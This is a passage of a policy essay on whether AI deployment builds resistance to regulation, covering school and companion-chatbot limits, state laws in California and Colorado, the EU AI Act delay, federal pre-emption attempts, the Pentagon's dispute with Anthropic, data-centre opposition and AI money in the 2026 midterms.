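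Nobody knows how much the pupils relied on AI before the ban. City officials have admitted that they have little data on its use, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Parents of eighth-graders and ninth-graders, who fall on either side of the cut-off, are otherwise much alike, so a survey of both groups could show whether losing access for a year made families more or less favourable to the ban.

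The more immediate obstacle to a ban is that, as software companies add AI to ordinary products, schools may be unable to remove the AI without giving up the products. New York said it was disabling AI features in 38 programs that its schools already used, but did not name them. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, writes that turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. A ban could therefore fail even if every parent supported it.

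### Limits on companion chatbots

Two years before the GPT-4o protest, users of companion chatbots reacted strongly to a new restriction. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role play. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which about 37 per cent of Replika users described the chatbot as a partner, and users rated the relationship above most of their human ones. Lai cites another study in which users spoke of the change as their companion's death.

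In March the company restored the old behaviour only for people who had joined before February. This was the same compromise as exempting existing products from a new rule, and it left the people with the strongest attachments exposed to whatever risks had prompted the change.

Replika's users had less leverage over the Italian data protection authority than over the company, because the authority did not depend on their subscriptions. Days before the change, it had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

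Some heavy users of AI chatbots, like many smokers, might welcome a limit on the product they are attached to rather than defend it. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Difficulty controlling one's own use was the most common group of themes, and many posts concerned relapse and recovery. People join such communities because they are worried, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is.

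Most restrictions on companion chatbots so far have concerned children. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations. It was facing lawsuits that linked its chatbots to teenagers' suicides. Some teenagers posted farewells to their characters, but the company kept to its decision. In most markets, OpenAI has introduced software that estimates whether a user is under 18. It is also working on a version of ChatGPT for adults with fewer restrictions, so protecting children may make it easier for companies to relax the rules for adults.

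California's experience suggests that companies oppose limits on companion chatbots more effectively than young users do. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users known to be minors to take breaks. He vetoed a stricter bill that technology trade groups had lobbied against. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said he vetoed it because it could amount to a total ban for minors, who needed to learn to use AI safely because it was already shaping their world.

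## Companies and governments that depend on AI

The trade groups that lobbied against California's stricter chatbot bill mostly represent companies that build or sell technology. Many other organisations now earn money from AI or use it in their daily work, and the cost of a rule to each of them may range from almost nothing to a great deal.

### What each group could lose

Developers have the most direct stake, because a rule can stop them from selling their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in April 2026 that its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A rule that took its models off the market for three months would have cost it about $2 billion in sales at the 2025 rate and more than $7 billion at the April 2026 rate.

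Deployers lose most when a rule removes a model they use or restricts how they use it. A hospital will care if it has to assess every system that helps decide a patient's treatment, but it has little reason to care whether a developer must publish test results.

Suppliers of chips and power depend on companies building data centres, but it hardly matters to them whose models run there. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Early in 2026, Amazon planned capital spending of about $200 billion for the year and Google's owner, Alphabet, at least $175 billion, much of it for data centres. Both companies also own part of Anthropic, rent computing power to it and develop their own models. A rule that hurt Anthropic could therefore cost them money as its investors and suppliers but bring customers to their own models.

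Investors in AI include a growing number of ordinary savers. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the offering was the largest of its kind on record. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17 per cent that day, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the new shareholders own only about 5 per cent of it. But about six in ten Americans own shares in some company, often through a pension or index fund. Most of them probably don't know how much of their savings depends on AI, so they are unlikely to organise. A company can still tell legislators that a rule would hurt pensioners.

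*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) links a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares after the November midterm elections to the prospect of a Democratic Congress. But share prices move for many reasons, and Anthropic still found buyers for its shares two weeks later.

Governments use AI in their agencies and tax the AI industry's profits, salaries and share sales. The table compares what each group could lose from the three kinds of rule set out at the start.

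| Group | Testing or disclosure | A limit on training larger models | Withdrawal of a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Staff time, some secrecy, perhaps a delayed launch | Future products | Current revenue |
| Deployers | Little, unless the duty falls on them | Improvements they had planned around | Part of their operations until they can switch |
| Suppliers of chips and power | Almost nothing | Orders for new data centres | Little, if customers move to another model |
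| Investors | Little | Much of the value of shares priced for growth | Heavy losses in one company |
| Governments | The cost of checking compliance | Tax revenue, and perhaps a military advantage | Systems that their agencies rely on |

### California's two attempts

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or comparable harm.

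OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Californian Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then dropped a proposed new state agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, supported the bill.

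Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, arguing that it would burden large models even in harmless uses and miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes a California veto, evidently this one, to intense lobbying by technology companies. Both explanations could be true, since lobbyists had made the same criticism of the bill. Newsom also had a financial reason to listen to them, because California relies heavily on income tax from its technology industry. He noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

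A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not require outside audits or stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but some technology trade groups still opposed it.

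Between the two bills, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million to more than 700 million. Users had little to do with the second bill being weaker, although the constituency argument predicts that result. Wiener had learned from Newsom's veto what the governor would not sign, and a panel of experts Newsom had appointed recommended focusing on transparency. Most large developers had already objected to the stronger version in 2024, so another year of deployment did not create their opposition.

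### Colorado's law and the companies that use AI

Colorado's 2024 AI Act put duties on deployers as well as developers, so it is a better test of how businesses that depend on AI respond to regulation. It covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies would have had to assess their systems, explain decisions to the people affected, and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

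Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, but he, the sponsor and the technology industry agreed to revise it before its effective date of February 2026. An attempt to revise it failed in the spring of 2025, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Polis then added the law to the agenda of an August special session, which he had called mainly to close a $750 million gap in the state budget. Legislators introduced four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*.

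Colorado's government was itself a deployer of AI. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports official estimates that complying with the law would cost the state between $2.5 million and $6 million a year. Even $6 million was less than 1 per cent of the state's budget gap, so these costs are unlikely to have been the main reason for reopening the law.

Negotiators nearly reached a compromise, but the talks collapsed mainly over how to divide liability for discrimination by AI between developers and deployers. The sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said that business, labour, consumer advocates and educators had agreed but "big tech didn't like the bill", KUNC reported. The legislature instead delayed the law until 30 June 2026, and the state's Chamber of Commerce welcomed the extra time.

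Rodriguez had an interest in blaming the technology companies, but deployers and developers were likely to clash anyway. If a bank's lending software discriminates, the bank would prefer the developer to pay. Deployers may therefore support a rule that puts more of the burden on developers, which makes them unreliable allies for developers.

Business Law Today argued that the delay was no victory for big technology companies, because the law still stood. xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the law in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked it on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

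The replacement law mostly requires disclosure. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documents that describe a system's uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the system's role in it. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

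Deployers appeared on both sides when a Senate committee heard evidence. The legislature's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists the hospital association, the association of school executives and the state's technology association as supporters. The American Civil Liberties Union and a disability coalition also supported the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several labour groups wanted amendments. With such a range of supporters, it is hard to describe the new law simply as something deployers forced on everyone else.

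The 2024 act never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*), and most of the new duties begin on 1 January 2027. Businesses have kept asking for more time. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado's attorney general to wait at least 12 months after publishing the final rules before applying them (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Banking and technology groups raised similar concerns, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

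### Europe's postponement

The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI but left most of them intact. The AI Act of 2024 requires risk management, suitable data and human oversight for systems that affect hiring, credit, policing and similar matters. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for eight categories of system. The deadline is August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

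Deployers helped bring about the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The companies included the airline Lufthansa and the supermarket chain Carrefour, as well as Mistral, a French AI developer. The European Commission had a practical reason to agree, because the bodies that write technical standards were behind schedule, and without those standards companies could not be sure how to comply. A firm that had only just started using AI would have had the same complaint, so the delay is weak evidence that businesses' dependence on AI changed the law.

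The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes added restrictions on AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent and simplified duties for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. A duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August.

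Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. If she is right, businesses will face the same obligations in late 2027 that they objected to in 2025. By then, many will have used high-risk systems for two more years, and they will know that the EU has already moved the deadline once.

### Federal attempts to block state rules

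Many AI companies want one national set of rules because following fifty different sets of state rules is expensive. Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could provide a national set of any strictness. However, the broadest American proposal so far would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without creating comparable federal ones.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
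|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | The House passed it, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| November–December 2025 | Republican leaders tried to add a similar ban to other legislation | Congress did not pass it |
| December 2025 | An executive order set up a task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funding | The Justice Department joined the legal challenge to Colorado's law |
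| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | No law so far |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law can override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal in late November |
| June–November 2026 | A bipartisan House bill to limit state rules for developers | Its Democratic sponsor now wants to protect stricter state laws |

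*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) covers the second attempt. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) traces the later attempts and quotes EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

The House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 covers two of these areas. In November Trahan called for the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could keep more protective ones.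 Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes her version more likely to advance than it was in June, although President Trump could still veto it.

Not all developers supported pre-emption. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban in June 2025. The Senate vote suggests that even a well-funded industry can lose badly when a proposal attracts wide attention. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers, and few senators wanted to defend the ban once it looked likely to fail.

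### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

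The accord's first deadline is 31 December. Each company has agreed that by then it will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

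OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have made outside audits compulsory. Two years later they have agreed to hire auditors, but no attorney general can sue them if they stop. The accord could make a later law easier to pass, because a company that already pays for an audit loses less when audits become mandatory. It could also reduce demand for such a law, just as Campbell saw a partial solution reduce demand for a full one in American health insurance. The FRONTIER Act, which also deals with third-party audits, will give Congress an early chance to choose between these outcomes.

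### How companies influence AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how industry influences American policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a table of possible methods of influence and said which mattered most.

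Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, for instance by arguing that regulation would help China win an AI race. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying, came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important, although AI companies and investors have since put large sums into elections.

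Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. These counts reflect the beliefs of a small group of experts, and a method that companies use often may still change few decisions. The group included no developers, who could have described their own aims differently.

Very little of this influence depended on users. One interviewee worried that AI companies might copy Uber by sending political appeals to customers, and another that they might operate first and force governments to legalise them later, but both were talking about the future. Another said that developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully. Even so, industry was already influential. Wei and colleagues cite research that found 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 had industry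 clients.

A later executive order is a clearer example of companies changing a particular text. The May 2026 draft would have asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release. President Trump postponed signing it after industry figures, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, objected, according to PPC Land. The version he signed on 2 June asked for about a month, and Defense One covered it under the headline *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, Fortune (2026) reports. The sequence suggests that industry objections shortened the period, though officials may have had other reasons.

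The White House accord also raises a problem because it makes AI companies responsible for hiring their own auditors. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had said that an auditor may judge AI companies too gently if it depends on them for income or if its staff move in the same circles.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can depend on an AI developer while also fighting it, as the American military did with Anthropic. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was the first leading model to run on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 defense officials demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

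On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but he gave the Defense Department six months to phase out its Claude model because the department could not replace it immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials had previously used only for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

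The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Newsweek reported that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time, so the military was relying on the model in combat a day after the president had told the government to stop using it.

The government's dependence on AI gave Anthropic little protection, because the government could turn to other developers. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the order. The military was willing to stop using Claude after a delay, but it showed no sign of wanting to stop using AI altogether.

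Officials wanted more power over the developer, including the power to decide how the military could use its model, and fewer limits on their own use. Reliance on AI seems to have encouraged both demands. The June executive order followed a similar pattern, since early access to models helps the government defend its networks and learn about new capabilities first. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected that the government was keeping the process for this priority access confidential.

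Accidents could change what a government wants, but a government may be slow to examine its own accidents. One American strike in the Iran war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials cited by Newsweek blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. An agency investigating an AI failure in its own operations has less reason to publish evidence that might support stricter rules.

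This is only one case, and the administration involved already disliked regulation. A government with different priorities might respond to the same dependence by requiring more testing of the models its soldiers use, much as it tests aircraft.

### Deployment or ordinary lobbying?

Companies opposed AI rules before many people depended on their products. Time magazine reported in 2023 that in September 2022, two months before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk. Mistral started in April 2023 and was seeking an exemption from the AI Act within months. Wei and colleagues' interviewees singled out its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister who had previously criticized technology companies. Neither developer had a large group of dependent customers to call on, but both expected future profits that a rule could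 threaten.

Developers' positions also vary more than their financial stakes would suggest. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support in 2024, when its annualised revenue was below $1 billion, and endorsed SB 53 a year later, when its annualised revenue was about $5 billion. SB 53 was the milder bill, so Anthropic's views may have changed as it grew. But its support for both bills is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that developers become more hostile to regulation as they earn more. Musk supported SB 1047, but his company sued to stop Colorado's law.

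Deployment did widen the range of organisations with an interest in AI rules. Supermarkets, airlines, hospitals and banks would have had little reason to comment on the rules if they had not used AI or planned to. This supports the constituency argument's first premise, that deployment gives new groups a stake. The second premise, that the stake grows with time, has much less support here. Deployers in Colorado and Europe mainly complained about paperwork, liability and deadlines, which are about as burdensome for a bank that adopted AI last month as for one that can no longer work without it.

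If deployers resist rules because of ordinary lobbying, they should oppose any rule that costs them money, whenever it arrives. But if they resist because they depend on AI, they should object most to rules that would take it away, and those that have used it longest should object most strongly. To test this, researchers could start with the comments that businesses sent to Colorado's attorney general, which show which provisions each business dislikes, and compare them with records of when each business adopted AI.

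Firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, so a staggered launch would give better evidence. Suppose a company that sells record-keeping software adds AI for half of its hospital customers in one year and for the other half two years later, in an order unrelated to the hospitals' politics. At the start, 10 per cent of hospitals in each half oppose a rule that would withdraw unsafe models. After two years, 30 per cent of the early group oppose it, compared with 18 per cent of the group still waiting. Opposition rose by 8 points without the AI, so deployment caused the other 12 points of the early group's 20-point rise.

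Researchers would then have to check whether this opposition changes votes. They could compare legislators whose districts have many hospitals that began using AI early with those whose districts have many that began late, controlling for party and donations from developers. If the hospitals' views changed but the legislators' votes did not, dependence would have created opponents of the rule without making it harder to pass.

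## Groups that deployment turns against AI

The main objection to the constituency argument is that deployment creates opponents of AI as well as defenders. A hospital that relies on an AI model may oppose a rule that would take the model away, while a family living next to the data centre that runs it may want the site closed. As more people use AI, it needs more electricity and land and threatens more jobs. A safety rule does worse after deployment only if its opponents gain strength faster than its supporters.

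### How a policy can undermine itself

Jacobs and Weaver (2014), in *When Policies Undo Themselves*, describe three ways a policy can weaken its own support and make a major change more likely. They write about public policy, but their reasoning applies to AI if leaving it largely unregulated counts as a policy.

A policy may impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organised. A journalists' union, for example, might accept AI as a research tool and then campaign against it when publishers start replacing reporters. Because the union already exists, it can react much faster than a group that still has to form.

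Politicians may also appeal to voters' loss aversion to win support for regulation. Wansley used loss aversion to explain why people resist a rule that takes something from them, but a household whose electricity bill rises by $20 a month has lost something too. A candidate can blame that loss on AI companies and the politicians who welcomed them.

Third, new alternatives may appear. People may put up with an arrangement they dislike if nobody offers a better one. A state legislator who wanted to regulate AI in 2023 had few laws to copy, but by 2026 California and Colorado had both passed some.

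Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, had already argued that this kind of feedback is probably very common, although most researchers had focused on feedback that strengthens a policy. *Limiting Policy Backlash* adds that people sometimes turn against a policy because it seems to disrespect their values, and that a backlash can affect the next political contest without reversing the policy.

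### How Germany's solar boom created opponents

Schmid and colleagues showed how Germany's renewable energy policies built a coalition of supporters. Dehler-Holland's *From virtuous to vicious cycles* combined earlier studies of the country's solar subsidies between 1999 and 2017 and found that rapid growth also strengthened the opposition.

Dehler-Holland distinguishes three feedback loops. In the technology loop, subsidies attract firms, which create jobs and lobby for more support. In the cost loop, the total bill grows with each installation, and the people who pay it object. In the side-effects loop, a technology conflicts with other things people value, as German biogas did when it competed with food crops for land.

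The renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed new solar installations 50.6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. Electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge on their bills. Utilities took little part in the debate over the law because they were more concerned about the nuclear phase-out and a newly liberalised market. After parliament removed a cap on subsidised solar capacity in 2004, solar firms and jobs multiplied, and politicians of every party praised the law.

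Panel prices then fell faster than the subsidies, so people installed far more panels than the government had planned. The surcharge rose from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to more than 6 cents in 2014. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year then paid about €220 instead of about €70. Utilities and the main industry federation used the surcharge as an argument against the law, and by the 2013 election all the major parties agreed that it needed reform.

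The solar industry still had enough allies to prevent deeper cuts. In Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic, solar markets collapsed after governments withdrew support, whereas Germany kept building solar at a slower pace. Dehler-Holland suggests that this was because Germany had firms at every stage of solar production, and these firms had close ties to state governments in the east. This is an extreme case, so it shows that growth can strengthen both sides, but it doesn't show which side usually wins.

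The German reforms mostly addressed the complaint about cost. Once the surcharge stopped rising, the pressure on politicians eased, and attention turned increasingly to phasing out coal. Anger about the cost of AI could likewise lead to cheaper electricity and then fade.

### What AI's opponents want

AI's opponents have different grievances, and most of them want something other than safer models.

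| Group | What they have lost or fear losing | What they typically want |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of data centres | Affordable electricity, water, quiet and open land | Bans, size limits or a local vote |
| Workers who fear replacement | Jobs, pay and control over their work | Limits on automation and a say in how employers use AI |
| Parents | Their children's safety and education | Age limits and restrictions in schools |
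| Artists | Income and control over their work | Consent and payment when developers train on it |
| People worried about catastrophe | In the worst case, their lives | Compulsory testing, or a halt to the most powerful models |

Artists began organising early. In January 2023 three illustrators sued the makers of image generators for training on their work without permission. Two years later, more than a thousand musicians released an album of near-silent recordings to protest against a British plan to let developers use copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Developers could meet these demands by paying for training data, but the resulting models might be just as dangerous.

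People who fear an AI catastrophe come closest to wanting the safety rules this argument is about. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be safe and the public strongly supported building them. Many people who fear a catastrophe were worried before chatbots existed, so deployment did not create their concern, though it may have made it easier for others to take seriously.

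The groups sometimes work together. The actors' union supported California's SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophes, although its members were more immediately worried about studios copying their voices and faces.

Polls have found widespread unease about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently". That question measured concern about job losses across the country, and many of those concerned may have felt secure in their own jobs.

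Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

People can oppose a data centre without giving up AI, because a chatbot works just as well from a data centre in another state. In a 2025 survey, Gallup gave Americans a harder choice, and 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But none of these questions was about giving up a tool people already relied on.

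### Two networks and one New York primary

Donors from the AI industry tried to influence the 2026 midterm elections mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a national law that would override state rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Industry-backed super PACs also aimed to punish lawmakers who promoted state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

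A rival network that supports stronger regulation, Public First, followed a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and some of the company's researchers contributed. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to an associated non-profit. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that the company barred the non-profit from spending the gift on elections, though such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

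Anthropic and its staff helped fund the side that wanted stricter rules for their own industry. They may sincerely fear what AI could do, but compulsory testing would also cost Anthropic less than a competitor that tests its models less thoroughly. Either way, developers did not act as the united group that Olson's logic would predict.

The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where they spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. In the state assembly, Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for large AI developers. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together they spent about $23 million by this count, slightly more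 than Sledge's total.

Bores lost in June even though his supporters' network had outspent the opposing one by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for regulation. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending range from about $50 million to $79 million, depending on the date and on which groups and races they include. In mid-August, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported $55.5 million of spending on federal races. AI-focused groups had raised $107 million by then, so much of the money was still available for the autumn.

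| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | The two main networks' spending on the primaries | Sledge |
| $55.5 million | AI-focused groups' spending on federal races by mid-August | Jenkins |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' independent spending by 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole campaign | Stan |

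The August and $79 million totals both come from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, so the difference between them mostly reflects spending in the last months of the campaign. Gage uses a separate tracker, based on reports to the Federal Election Commission. Official reports and press accounts can differ even for a single candidate. Leading the Future's support for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, was $3.2 million according to official reports and $4.8 million according to press accounts.

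Gage attributes $27.9 million of the $72.3 million to groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million to groups favouring stronger rules. Some of the industry's money may be missing from public records. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

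### The general election

Sledge found that by late October AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The 5 per cent figure depends on independent ratings of which races were close and leaves out the final days of the campaign. It may not include South Carolina, where Graham's defeat was one of the biggest surprises of election night. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

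Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Besides South Carolina, it lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. It did better in Florida's 25th district, where Democrat Jared Moskowitz defeated a Republican supported by Public First. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and says it will compete again in 2028.

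Public First supported candidates from both parties, but its Democrats did much better than its Republicans. Gage lists four Republicans who lost and four Democrats who won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's two safety bills. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was one of the few Republicans to win with the network's support.

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make support from the AI industry a liability. Their funders included AI workers, Democratic donors and the American Federation of Teachers, even though the industry had funded the union's AI training academy. All ten candidates they targeted in the general election lost. Gage counts eleven defeats because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who is counted twice.

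Most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either of the main AI networks lost. Party therefore explains the results better than AI money does.

### Forty of 41 local votes

Opponents of data centres had the most success where voters could decide directly. On the day of the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40.

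*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of these measures in Ohio, which has more than 200 data centres. Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Seven measures in Illinois also went against development. One Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

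Voters were concerned about issues including electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds that Black environmental organisers had been fighting the industry for years. This illustrates Jacobs and Weaver's point that new losses have more political effect when they fall on people who are already organised.

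The result probably overstates nationwide opposition, because such measures tend to appear where a project has already caused a dispute. Some measures were only advisory. But the Gallup survey suggests that these communities were not unusual, as does CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which reports exit polls showing large majorities against local data centres.

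### Did AI decide the midterms?

In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polling as evidence that data centres were a top issue. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, in which AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

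These findings are compatible if the exit poll asked people to rate AI on its own and Cygnal asked them to choose between issues. A voter could call AI, prices, health care and corruption all major factors and still choose prices as the main one. Many voters cared about AI, as the 56 per cent shows, but the 1 per cent suggests that few would have voted differently without it.

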